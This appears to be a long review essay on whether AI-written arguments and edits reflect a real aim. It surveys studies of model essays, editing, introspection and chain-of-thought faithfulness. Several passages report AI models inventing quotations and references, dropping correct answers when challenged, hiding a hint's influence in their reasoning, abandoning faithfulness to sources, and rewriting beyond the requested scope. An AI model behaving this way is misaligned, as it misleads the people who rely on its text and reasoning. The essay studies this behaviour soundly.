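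Software can do part of this work. The writing tool in *LogicTree* (2026) reports an error when a claim has no evidence or when another statement connects to nothing. It would probably catch the sentence about 1962, but it might well pass the paragraph about buses, which has good evidence for its own claim. The tool checks how the support is arranged, not whether any of it is true.

An argument map can also contain errors introduced by the mapper. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that 32 percent of an earlier program's reconstructions included premises that did nothing to prove the conclusion. They use a logic solver to remove any premise that no valid proof needs. In *IntelliProof*, Eskandari Miandoab, Kowalyshyn and colleagues (2025) instead show the user a justification for each link, so that the user can disagree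 with it.

### Early analyses by hand

In September 2020 the *Guardian* published an opinion article by GPT-3, an OpenAI model released two years before ChatGPT. The prompt was to convince readers that they had nothing to fear from AI. Hinton and Wagemans (2023), in *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, found an argument in only nine of the article's 17 paragraphs. They analysed five of these arguments and accepted one, that GPT-3 is a servant of humans because it does only what humans program it to do. One of the others was circular (people needn't worry because they have nothing to fear), and another called for robot rights, which was off topic. Even the argument they accepted needs a further step to reach the article's conclusion, and that step is weak because a servant of some people can harm others.

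This analysis can't show whether GPT-3 had one aim throughout the article, because editors had pasted it together from eight outputs and Hinton and Wagemans judged each argument separately.

*Experimenting with ChatGPT in the Teaching of Argumentative Writing*, by Rocci and D'Agostino, describes a course in Lugano where students gave ChatGPT an opinion article and asked for a 400-word response taking the opposite side. The students then revised the response and mapped its argument. Across 15 exercises, the maps contained very few counterarguments. ChatGPT had barely engaged with the articles' reasons, and some students polished the style without fixing this. Three students didn't notice that ChatGPT had rewritten the article instead of opposing it.

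The students consistently corrected invented references but were much less consistent in correcting reasons that missed the point. One student who did notice such a reason was working on a *Wall Street Journal* editorial about what Ukraine needed to win its war. ChatGPT argued against sending weapons, whereas the editorial, as the student read it, assumed the United States would send them and argued that it should hurry. The exercise suggests that a reader can edit a fluent text closely without noticing which position it supports. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT, since many of the students were still learning to draw maps and two of the four articles suited the task badly.

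A text can also have a clear thesis and no real support for it. Banting (2025), in *Simulated Social Action*, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude for original literary criticism of *Anne of Green Gables*. Each essay had a clear central claim. Copilot's essay claimed that the landscape acts as a moral agent, and quoted "the trees whispered" and "the hills watched" as evidence. Neither phrase is in the book, where only people whisper and watch. Claude's essay had a paragraph on how the spare room, which it described as Anne's bedroom, changes over the story, but in the novel Anne's guardian rules out giving her that room.

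An argument map of Copilot's essay would look respectable, because it would show what the fake quotations would support if they were real. The quotations fit the thesis so neatly that the thesis probably influenced what Copilot wrote. That fit is some evidence of an aim, but it also makes the essay more likely to mislead a reviewer who reads for the aim without looking anything up.

Banting's main objection is that the essays aren't readings of the novel at all. She sees criticism as something critics do for one another, in response to a particular book and to what other people have written about it. She expects later models to make fewer mistakes and thinks this might only conceal the problem. But Claude had told her that it didn't have the full text. If someone gave a current model the novel and every quotation was accurate, a reviewer could assess its reading in the ordinary way. The objection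 that there is no critic behind the essay would remain, but a reviewer who only wants to know whether the reading is right could accept that.

The linguists Kevin Jiang and Ken Hyland compared 145 ChatGPT essays with 145 by British students, on subjects such as transport, boxing and the lottery. *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy* (Hyland, 2026) summarises their five studies. ChatGPT's essays were fluent and coherent, with clearly marked stages, but they had fewer hedges, emphatic words, expressions of attitude, questions to the reader and personal asides. ChatGPT favoured phrases such as "the role of", while the students more often used phrases such as "it is important to note". Hyland concludes that ChatGPT's essays lack authorial presence. That may be true, but it is more about style than argument. A writer can support a claim without personal asides, and can write "it is important to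 note" before an unimportant point. ChatGPT's essays also all came from one version of the model, with deliberately plain prompts.

### The same debates, argued by people and models

To tell whether an essay's thesis reveals anything about its author in particular, a researcher needs many essays on the same question. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,039 human essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* feature "Room for Debate", in which invited writers answer one question in a few hundred words each. It adds 448 longer responses from 61 *Boston Review* forums, and 23,381 essays that five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) wrote on the same questions.

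The models wrote essays under three prompting conditions. In the "vanilla" condition, a model received only the question. In the "diversified" condition, it had to write a set of essays at once and make their claims, reasons and structure as different as possible. In the "position-guided" condition, it received one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and wrote as that person.

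There were too many essays to compare by hand, so Kim and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, as a judge. It extracted each essay's main argument and its sub-arguments, the separate reasons and evidence behind it. It then labelled pairs of arguments from the same debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels counted as a match. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 pairs of main arguments. Gemini agreed with each researcher about whether the arguments matched in 93 percent of pairs, and the two researchers agreed with each other in 90 percent.

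An argument is unique if it matches no other in its group. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculate what share of arguments would be unique in a random sample of m from a group of n:

U = average over all n arguments of C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1),

where d is how many others an argument matches and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

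Suppose five people answer a question. Two make the same argument, and the other three each make one of their own. Three of the five arguments are unique, so U is 60 percent. In a sample of three, the three unmatched arguments are still always unique when drawn. Each of the matching two is unique only if the other two arguments drawn are both unmatched ones, which has a probability of C(3, 2) / C(4, 2) = 3/6. U is then (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5, or 80 percent. Because the same essays look more varied in a smaller sample, Kim and colleagues compare people and models at the same sample size, m.

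These are the main results for people and for models that received only the question:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique sub-arguments, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Unique sub-arguments, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |
| Essays taking a strong stance, *New York Times* yes-or-no debates | 76.1% | 63.4% |

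One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The position in all five models' essays was that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued much the same. Of the other seven, one thought that hygiene standards depend on culture, and another that purification rituals are a search for the sacred.

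Part of the gap in main arguments probably comes from how the two groups were assembled. The newspaper's editors presumably invited people who would disagree, whereas each model answered as if it were the only contributor. Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's several essays to one representative main argument, which leaves out its more unusual answers.

The diversified prompt makes the comparison fairer, and it made the models' main arguments much more varied. GPT's were unique 45 percent of the time and Gemini's 82 percent, which is higher than the human rate. But a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct main arguments that people made. Together, the five models found 98 percent of the arguments that several people made and 68 percent of those that only one person made. Between 40 and 52 percent of each model's main arguments matched none of the human writers'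 arguments. The models could vary their theses when asked, but the new theses were often not ones that people with some knowledge of the subject had wanted to defend.

### Reasons that would suit anyone

The sub-argument figures are more useful to a reviewer because they concern how an author supports a thesis. For the *New York Times* comparison, Kim and colleagues used 16 debates in which at least three people and all five models had made the same main argument. Even then, the people's reasons varied much more than the models' did. Telling the models whom they were writing as increased the variety only a little. When one model wrote as several people, 18.4 percent of its sub-arguments were unique, less than half the rate among the people.

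These percentages depend heavily on what counts as the same reason. If only equivalent reasons count as the same, 94.9 percent of people's sub-arguments are unique, compared with 60.6 percent of the models'. The gap is still large, but the models mostly gave reasons that were similar but not equivalent.

The reasons also differed in kind. In a debate about cybersecurity, a human writer argued that companies could prevent breaches with complex passwords and frequent software updates. MiniMax argued that security failures create "significant externalities", because the damage spreads beyond the company to the public. Elsewhere, a person pointed out that over half of federal prisoners were serving time for drug offences, while Claude referred to what "research indicates" without naming any. Kim and colleagues found this contrast repeatedly when a judge model compared sets of reasons without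 knowing which were human.

Some of the models' reasons were general enough to serve either side. Kim and colleagues compared essays that took opposite positions in 26 yes-or-no debates. On average, 12.7 percent of the reasons in a pair of model essays matched a reason in the opposing essay, compared with 6.5 percent for people. This difference is weak evidence because it nearly disappears if only equivalent reasons count (0.7 and 0.5 percent). Sharing a reason with an opponent also isn't always a fault, since both sides in an argument about a drug should accept the same death figures.

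Training may explain some of the sameness. Kim and colleagues tried six automatic evaluators, including two trained on people's preferences, and all six tended to favour essays with common arguments over those with rare ones. Training a model to score well with such evaluators might push it towards common arguments.

The model essays still contain arguments. On yes-or-no questions, the models took a side in about 90 percent of their essays, and 77 percent of their main arguments on *New York Times* questions closely matched one that a person had made. Gemini extracted a main argument from every essay, but this is weaker evidence because its instructions required it to name one, and the researchers checked its extractions only on human essays. Even so, five models from five companies would be unlikely to reach the same thesis if their text were fluent only from sentence to sentence.

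But when models agree this much, a reader can't use prediction to test for an aim, because anyone who had seen a few model essays could have guessed the one on cleanliness from the question. The essay's reasons support its main claim, but they offer few clues to why this author holds it or what this author would refuse to give up. A campaigner who wants bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic would presumably object if an editor changed this to "investment in safer infrastructure". A reader would find it hard to point to a sentence in the generic version that its author would have reason to protect.

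This conclusion may not extend to other kinds of writing. The human contributors to "Room for Debate" could draw particular reasons from their jobs and histories, which a model given only a question couldn't do. A model that writes a memo from a hospital's own records could give reasons specific to that hospital. Kim and colleagues warn that their findings may not transfer to research or legal writing, and that an unusual argument isn't necessarily better.

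### Leaving things out

*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026) tests models that do have particular material to write from. The researchers gave four models the title and content of each of 76 published linguistics papers, along with details of the works its introduction cites. Each model wrote two introductions per paper, 608 in all. The researchers compared these with the originals using a scheme by the linguist John Swales, in which an introduction can make three moves: show that a subject matters, point to a gap or question in what people know about it, and present the new study. Each move has several possible steps.

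The human authors were more selective than the models, which made nearly all of the moves. Twenty-eight percent of the original introductions left out at least one whole move. The originals used an average of 5.3 of the ten steps, while the models averaged between 6.1 and 7.4, depending on the model and prompt. In 32 papers the human authors stated no explicit gap, but the models usually added one. For half of their introductions, the models also received Swales's definitions and a reminder that the moves could come in any order, yet these introductions followed the standard order more closely than the rest.

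A reader can learn something from what an author omits. A linguist who doesn't mention a gap in earlier research may think that colleagues already know about it, or that the study doesn't need one. A model may include a gap only because introductions usually have one, so a reviewer who asks the authors to defend it could be asking about something none of them had thought.

A reader who knows what to look for can see these differences. A student judged 120 introductions, half of them by Claude, and correctly identified the source of 90 percent, nearly always citing structure as a reason. But the student had learned beforehand which moves models overuse, so an ordinary reviewer would probably do worse. The scheme also labels a passage's purpose without testing whether its evidence supports its claim, so an introduction could contain every move in an unusual order and still be badly argued.

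Other recent comparisons also find model text more uniform. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) measured how evenly writers spread rhetorical devices through a text. On a scale where 1 is perfectly even, model texts averaged 0.75 and two groups of human texts 0.67 and 0.70. The study interprets this as habit, since a writer who used a device only when the argument called for it would use it less evenly. Models wrapped everything up at the end in 76 percent of texts, against 67 and 69 percent for the human groups, but that difference could easily be chance. Models didn't leave more unsaid, either. In the collection that Ryu and colleagues assembled, a model counted about 38 percent of the premises in ordinary model-written arguments as implicit, compared with 42 percent in essays from "Room for Debate".

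*Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) uses Rhetorical Structure Theory to draw each text as a tree of parts that serve other parts. It reports that model text has shallower trees than human text, and that more of the links in model text elaborate on a point or give a cause. A text with a shallow tree can still be a good argument, since three independent reasons for a claim make a very shallow tree. The paper also reports that the original structure survived both when a model polished a person's text and when someone reworked a model's text to make it seem human. The choices of whoever first organised a text may therefore remain after someone else has rewritten its sentences.

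## What editors find when they revise model text

In early 2026 Eve Fairbanks, who edits well-known authors, began receiving a kind of submission that was new to her. It was perfectly clean and evenly paced, in a tone both breezy and grandiose. In The Atlantic's *The Biggest Tell That Something Was Written By AI* (2026), she calls AI writing "almost impossible to edit" because every element is equally flawed, which leaves an editor no clear place to start. The words are oddly chosen, the structure makes little sense, parts of the argument are missing and some facts are wrong. She thinks these faults arise because the text has no train of thought behind it.

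Her complaint makes sense if the text has no aim, because an editor needs an aim to be faithful to. Suppose an editor has to cut an article on bicycle lanes from 900 words to 600. If its point is that the lanes should be separated from traffic, she keeps the paragraph on injuries at junctions and drops the one on the history of the bicycle. If it has no point, she has no reason to prefer either paragraph. She can still make it shorter and smoother, but she has to choose its point herself.

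But a text can also have an aim and contain too many errors for anyone to find it. The reviewer of the heart-drug paper could correct "lowers" because the rest of the paper was sound. Suppose five other passages independently indicate whether the authors meant "lowers" or "raises", and each is right 90 percent of the time. The majority will then be right 99 percent of the time. If each is right only 60 percent of the time, the majority will be right 68 percent of the time, and the reviewer would be unwise to change the word. An editor of such a text would also feel that she had nowhere to begin.

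Fairbanks describes texts she could tell were AI-written. She says some writers have a model compose a long essay from a two-sentence prompt. Others may have given a model detailed notes and sent her a text she edited without suspecting AI use.

She has a clearer example of a missing intention from her own life. Ten years ago she wrote an email to make up with a boyfriend, but never sent it because she couldn't get the phrasing right. Much later she realised she hadn't meant what she was trying to write. A model would have helped her finish the email, and anyone trying to work out what she meant would have been looking for an intention she didn't have.

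### What professional writers changed

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) reports how 18 writers with formal training in creative writing edited model text. The study started with published paragraphs, mostly from fiction but also from travel writing, food writing, personal essays and advice columns. For each paragraph, GPT-4o wrote a question that the paragraph could have answered, such as how Prague balances preservation with development. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each answered a third of the questions, under instructions to avoid clichés. The writers edited the resulting 1,057 paragraphs, which averaged 205 words, without knowing which model had written which. Current models are far more capable than these three, so any faults the writers found may be out of date.

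Eight writers first edited 200 paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. Chakrabarty and colleagues merged the resulting 50 labels into seven categories. In the main study, awkward wording accounted for 28 percent of the 8,035 edits, poor sentence structure for 20 percent, unnecessary exposition for 18 percent and clichés for 17 percent. The rest were for purple prose, lack of detail and inconsistent tenses. The proportions were similar for all three models.

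These writers found somewhere to begin. They made about eight edits per paragraph, averaging 10.2 in paragraphs they rated 2 out of 10 and 2.4 in those they rated 10. The edits for unnecessary exposition suggest almost the opposite of Fairbanks's complaint, because the writers were often cutting words that made the point too obvious by spelling out what a scene meant. One of them, who also edits for a magazine, objected to the "direct exposition of intended meanings".

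Three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the passages they marked averaged 0.57, or 0.23 if they also had to name the same fault. Some of this overlap would occur by chance. Writers who each marked a random 40 percent of a paragraph, for example, would score about 0.4.

Even when the writers agreed that a passage was faulty, they sometimes disagreed about how to fix it. In one paragraph, the narrator describes numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One writer shortened this to "The numbers stared back", another had the numbers racing upwards, and a third deleted the phrase. The narrator then leaves, apparently from a medical appointment, with an unsettling sense of mystery. One writer deleted the mystery and another kept it. The third had the narrator see the woman from the appointment whispering to a colleague and realise that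 she was holding something back. In the model's version, neither the narrator nor the woman had an answer yet, so this edit changed the story's events.

That looks like an editor supplying a point because the text didn't have one. But writers also disagree about how to fix fiction written by people, and Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't ask the writers in their study to edit human-written paragraphs for comparison.

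In a test of whether the edits were improvements, twelve of the writers ranked three versions of a paragraph: the model's original, a writer's edit and a model's edit. None judged a paragraph they had worked on before. They ranked the writer's edit first 65 percent of the time and the original last 60 percent, with the model's edit usually in between. Ordinary readers might have ranked the versions differently.

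For half of the paragraphs, the editing model was given the passages a writer had marked. It did no better on these than on the paragraphs where it had to find the faults itself, so finding them was apparently not the main difficulty. The models had particular trouble adding detail. One paragraph described a woman whose irritation at a noise "slowly morphed into a strange, disconnected calm". A writer explained the calm by adding that the noise meant she wasn't the only one awake. A model added that the thumping was almost hypnotic, which extends the description of the calm but gives a weaker reason for it.

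### Whether the edits changed the point

Chakrabarty and colleagues used an automatic score of semantic similarity to estimate how many edits changed the meaning. Of the 6,468 edits that weren't deletions, 70 percent scored above their threshold and counted as preserving the meaning. The other 30 percent, nearly two per paragraph, counted as changing it. In one of these edits, a model had written of "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them". The writer replaced this phrase with one about having time to think of what to say, and explained that the character hadn't told the others her boyfriend was black. The writer had decided what the unsaid words were, which the model's sentence didn't specify.

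The threshold is a rough guide, as Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge, because the scores form a continuum. Similarity is also a poor measure of whether an edit changes an argument. Changing "lowers" to "raises" in the heart-drug paper would probably score as a small edit, though it reverses the claim. A larger edit, such as replacing a paragraph of evidence with better evidence, might leave the conclusion unchanged.

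The writers could also see the question each paragraph was answering, which a reviewer often can't. One question was why a woman called Samantha had started to feel worse about the sacrifices she made for her children. Anyone who reads that question first knows what the paragraph is supposed to explain. The writers may therefore have worked out the aim from the question and not from the model's text.

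A 205-word sample also can't show whether a long text is coherent. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* quotes researchers who found that they could tell AI stories from human ones by their narrative structure, not just their style. Events in Claude's stories, for example, escalated notably little. An editor who saw only one paragraph of such a story couldn't notice this. Fairbanks's complaints about structure and missing pieces of argument also concern whole texts, so the paragraph edits don't refute them.

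### Editing a text with a label on it

Fairbanks believed she was editing AI text, and that belief can change how people edit. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed 869 keystroke recordings of people revising the abstracts of computer science papers. Some people revised the original abstract and others revised a model's version. Only some of the participants knew which version they had. Participants had an incentive to produce an abstract that expert reviewers would accept as faithful to the original.

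Among people with a master's degree or higher, learning that a model had written the abstract reduced the share of restructuring in their edits by 16 percentage points and increased the share of simple substitutions by 19. Learning that a person had written it had the opposite effect. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to stigma against AI text. Another explanation may be that people restructure a text to bring out its author's point, and don't try if they think it has no author. But each model abstract described a real paper, so editors had as much to be faithful to when they were told a model wrote it as when they weren't.

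In other respects, editing had similar results for both kinds of abstract. Da Silva and colleagues automatically scored each abstract on five qualities, including how clearly its sentences showed who did what and how well they connected. An abstract's score before editing explained 8.5 percent of the variation in how much editing improved it, while whether a person or a model had written it explained 0.4 percent. This counts against the idea that model text is especially hard to edit.

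The two kinds of abstract still differed after an average of about 300 keystroke-level edits per session, however. The model abstracts had better-built sentences but weaker coherence, as they had before editing. The coherence score reflects features such as whether neighbouring sentences have similar topics, so it doesn't measure whether the abstract makes a good case for the paper.

### When a model edits a person's text

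People's own writing is a better test of whether a model can follow an aim, because the author usually had one. Da Silva and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 revise the same human and model abstracts. On average, the weaker half of the abstracts rose from about the 27th percentile to the 47th. The stronger half mostly did not improve and became somewhat less coherent.

A model that ignored every abstract and wrote a typical one in its place would also have raised the weaker half to around the 50th percentile. But it would have lowered the stronger half to the same level. The stronger abstracts fell less than that, so the models were keeping much of what was good in them. The models could have improved the weaker half using general knowledge of what makes a good abstract, without understanding what these authors wanted to emphasise.

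Da Silva and colleagues also took 200 bursts of human editing and asked the models to improve the same passages. Where a person had changed a phrase, a model often changed whole sentences. Telling the models to match the person's scope reduced this but didn't stop it. An author who changes one phrase has usually decided that the rest of the sentence can stay. A model that rewrites the sentence overrides that decision, and in a long document the author may not notice. Wider edits can still serve the author's aim, since changing "most patients" to "some patients" may require changing the next sentence too. The models improved the weakest abstracts less when the instructions held them to the narrower scope.

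A model can also stay too close to the original wording. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, had several open models improve student essays and other short arguments, and looked most closely at the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It seldom added or deleted a sentence. In first drafts of essays about self-driving cars, it mostly merged sentences, about five or six times per essay. The number of sentences that a classifier labelled as premises fell by about five per essay, but two premises merged into one sentence count as one, so the model did not necessarily remove five reasons. Two reviewers who didn't know which version was which preferred the model's version 79 percent of the time.

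One student wrote that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars into driving down stairs, but didn't explain how. The model left the claim in without explaining it. An editor working from the student's aim would have had to explain it or cut it, because such an unlikely danger is poor support for any position on the cars. Where students had cited sources, the model invented more references. It continued the pattern of citing sources without serving its purpose, which is to let readers check a claim.

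Huber and Niklaus conclude, partly from comparing ten texts from each collection by hand, that the models didn't change the meaning of the arguments. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, reach the opposite conclusion about some of the same essays. They had 86 first drafts from 2021, each with an expert's comments and the student's own second draft. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the first drafts using the same comments, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's.

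They converted each draft into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar texts near one another. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and in similar directions, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. This is weak evidence that the models changed what the essays claimed, because embeddings also reflect style. For example, the models cut pronoun use by 40 to 60 percent when they made general revisions.

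One example is more worrying than the averages. A student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When Claude Haiku edited the text for grammar, it wrote that America was not ready because "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The conclusion is the same, but the reason now supports the opposite one. Correcting the grammar didn't require this change, and an editor following the student's argument would not have made it.

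In another example, GPT-5 mini kept a student's conclusion in favour of the cars but removed the preceding list of objections and the remark that both sides had valid points. A reader could no longer tell how seriously the student had taken the other side. Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed conclusions, but they rely on examples, which can't establish how often this happens. Huber and Niklaus could easily have missed a rare reversal in a sample of ten texts, and they studied a different model.

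People who let a model do more of the writing may express less of their own position. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 69 percent higher among these heavy users than among people who had no model. Essays by people who used it mainly for information or advice were much like those written without it.

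The heavy users chose to rely on the model, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with. They were about as satisfied with their essays as the people who wrote alone, but found them less creative and less in their own voice. If some of them did have a firm opinion that the essay left out, a reviewer could read the essay carefully, find a clear and balanced aim, and still be wrong about what its author thought.

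### An experiment on whole arguments

Researchers who study revision often ask about the editor's intention instead of the author's. In *Making Revisions Understandable*, Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) survey work on *edit intentions*, the reasons behind particular changes, such as correcting grammar, adding information or removing repetition. They leave connecting edits of single sentences with goals for the whole document, such as developing an argument, to future research. Until someone does this, two editors can both cut a sentence as repetitive while disagreeing about what the document is for.

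None of the editing studies described here had people revise whole model-written arguments and then checked whether they agreed on each argument's aim. Researchers could test this with, say, 40 memos of 1,500 words, half written by people and half by models from the same set of briefs. Some briefs would state a position, and others would ask an open question, such as what a hospital should do about a drug. Several editors would revise each memo, but only half of them would see the brief. Nobody would tell the editors who wrote the memo, since Da Silva and colleagues found that knowing this affects how people edit.

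Before making any changes, each editor would write down the memo's main aim and say which of ten proposed changes its author would accept. The researchers would also ask people who knew only the memo's subject to guess the same things, because models' theses are often predictable from the question. If A is the proportion of pairs of editors who agree after reading the memo, and A₀ is the proportion of pairs who agree from the subject alone, the memo's own contribution is

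(A − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

If half of the pairs agree from the subject alone and 80 percent agree after reading, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

If editors who hadn't seen the brief scored as well on the models' memos as on the human ones, readers could identify the aim of model text about as well as that of human text. If editors scored well on the models' memos only when they had the brief, reviewers would need to see the prompt. When a brief states a position, editors who see it could agree about the main aim just by copying it, so their answers about the proposed changes would be more informative. Memos written from open questions would also be more informative, because those briefs don't contain the answer.

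The researchers could also reverse a comparison in each memo, as Claude Haiku did in the student's essay, and see whether editors notice and repair it in the same way. A second group of editors could disregard the author and build the strongest argument they can from the same material. If the hospital's doctors, without knowing which group had edited which memo, found the second group's versions just as sound and useful, then editors could do this job without working out the author's aim, even where the memo had one.

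## Whether a model can explain and defend what it wrote

Eve Fairbanks, the editor who found AI text almost impossible to edit, asked ChatGPT Pro whether it could viciously dismantle an argument about the stock market. It replied that it could be dismissive of market delusions wearing "a little tech-futurist hat". In The Atlantic, she describes asking why the hat was little and not big. ChatGPT answered that "little" was funnier, because it made the delusion look like a raccoon that had found a conference badge. She asked why it had chosen a raccoon and not a dog or a frog, and it said that frogs have "existential agency" while raccoons have "logistical agency". When she finally asked what it would say if she told it that the raccoon made no sense as a metaphor, it said it would agree.

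Fairbanks thinks all AI writing is like this underneath. ChatGPT's first answer was better than she allows, since a small hat does make a pompous idea look sillier, and a comic writer might have given the same reason. The raccoon appeared only in that answer, so she was later asking ChatGPT to explain an explanation. Even when it conceded, ChatGPT made a sensible point, that a metaphor can survive only "one or two explanatory layers". But nothing in the exchange shows that any of these reasons had led it to write "little".

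ChatGPT may have both invented a reason afterwards and given up its position because someone pushed. A model can make either mistake without the other. It might cite a trial in a hospital memo for a good reason and still drop the citation when a doctor sounds annoyed, or it might stubbornly defend the citation with a reason it has just made up. A reviewer is less likely to notice the invented reason, because a competent author would also have a ready answer.

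### Whether the model meant the words

Users of some models can write the beginning of the model's answer themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this technique to test whether Anthropic's Claude models could tell what they had meant to say. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident.

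Anyone reading the conversation could have guessed that the model had not meant "bread", because the word had nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey therefore changed the model's activations. He recorded them when the model was asked to talk about bread, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the activations from before the planted answer. The model then became more likely to say that it had meant "bread". Adding the concept only after the planted answer did not have a similar effect, so the model apparently relied on what it had been ready to say earlier.

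Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and weaker in many of the others. He suggests that a model may check whether the word fits its earlier activations, which wouldn't require a memory of deciding to say it.

The models also invented reasons. When a model accepted a word that Lindsey had planted, it explained why the word had come to mind. One explanation was plausible enough that the model asserted it confidently, but in the "bread" example the model noticed that its explanation was bizarre and retreated from it. Reviewers mostly ask why, and a model can make up its answer to that question even when its answer to "Did you mean this?" depends on what happened inside it.

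*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also reports a harder test, in which Lindsey told the models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the thought in about 20 percent of trials. The publicly released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without one. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that four open models often mistook a concept suggested by the prompt for an injected one, so they may notice only that something is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models could tell that something had happened but often named the wrong concept, guessing common words such as "apple". These criticisms are another reason to trust a model's yes or no more than its elaborations,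 although they don't apply directly to the planted words.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested for an intention that covers more than one word and is closer to the subject of a text. They asked Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began the answer for it with "Haggis is". The model correctly reported that someone else had started the answer. When they replaced its stored activations for the question with those for a question about haggis, it stopped reporting this. The replacement had this effect for all five subjects they tried, even when they made it after the model had finished its answer. The model was comparing the text with a stored idea of its topic, though not necessarily of a thesis, and the test used only short answers to simple questions.

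Models are less reliable about longer passages that argue for something. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as indie games over blockbusters, and planted text arguing for the other side. In the ordinary test, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9 and 35 percent of these passages, depending on where they were planted, so it usually claimed as its own an argument it would not normally have made. It never disowned text it had written. Stronger prompting raised the rate at which it disowned planted reasoning to 95 percent.

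The models may also have claimed authorship because the work was successful. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to say they had written a record of programming work if the work had succeeded. If a reviewer asks a model whether it stands by a paragraph, the answer may show only whether the model rates the paragraph as good.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

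A reviewer could instead read the chain of thought, which the model at least wrote before anyone questioned it. Researchers often test whether a chain of thought is accurate by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that the answer is probably B. If the hint changes the model's answer, an accurate chain of thought should mention it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes two studies, by Turpin and colleagues (mentioned earlier) and by Chen and colleagues (2025), in which models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it. But it also cites two studies from 2025 in which the reasoning tended to be accurate when the model needed it to reach the answer. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that models often keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

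These results suggest that a reviewer should trust the chain of thought more for some questions than for others. A model that calculates a dose in six steps probably needs to write them down, so the steps are likely to be how it got the dose. But a model can decide to recommend a drug without writing anything, so three paragraphs weighing the evidence may have played no part in the decision.

Even when a model's reasoning reaches the right answer, its reply may give a different one. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-32B 700 general-knowledge questions in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* and challenged each answer eight times without offering new evidence. One question was where in the throat tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After a single "Are you sure?", the model's chain of thought went through the options again and arrived at "The answer is C", but its reply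 to the user was D.

With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B abandoned a correct answer at some point on 12 percent of the questions, compared with 30 percent with reasoning off. But in about half of the cases where it first abandoned a correct answer, its reasoning still ended with that answer. Li and colleagues tried to fix this by rewriting each answer to match the reasoning, but accuracy fell because under pressure the reasoning also contained the wrong answers the user had suggested.

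A chain of thought can also state a reason that doesn't appear in the finished text. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to source documents when their task required it. In 65 percent of its chains of thought, Claude Sonnet argued itself out of doing so, for example by deciding that the source was misinformation. When GPT-4o failed, it typically reasoned only about the document's structure and then departed from the source. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81 percent of its chains. The paper treats Claude's reasoning as more dangerous than GPT-4o's because it looks responsible, but a reviewer who had the original instructions could at least see where Claude departed from them, while GPT-4o's reasoning would give the reviewer nothing to question.

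*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) suggests that models' reasoning can look better than it is because developers reward models for giving reasons that people find good. The models then learn which explanations people accept, regardless of what produced the answer. This is plausible, but such rewards may also teach models to have good reasons, as exams can teach pupils to understand a subject.

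Reviewers can't simply look up how far to trust a particular model's reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests of whether its models' chains of thought reflect their actual reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests, but the two companies' tests measure different things. Mayne and colleagues' outside evaluation of 18 frontier models may be a better basis for comparison.

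### Giving way when challenged

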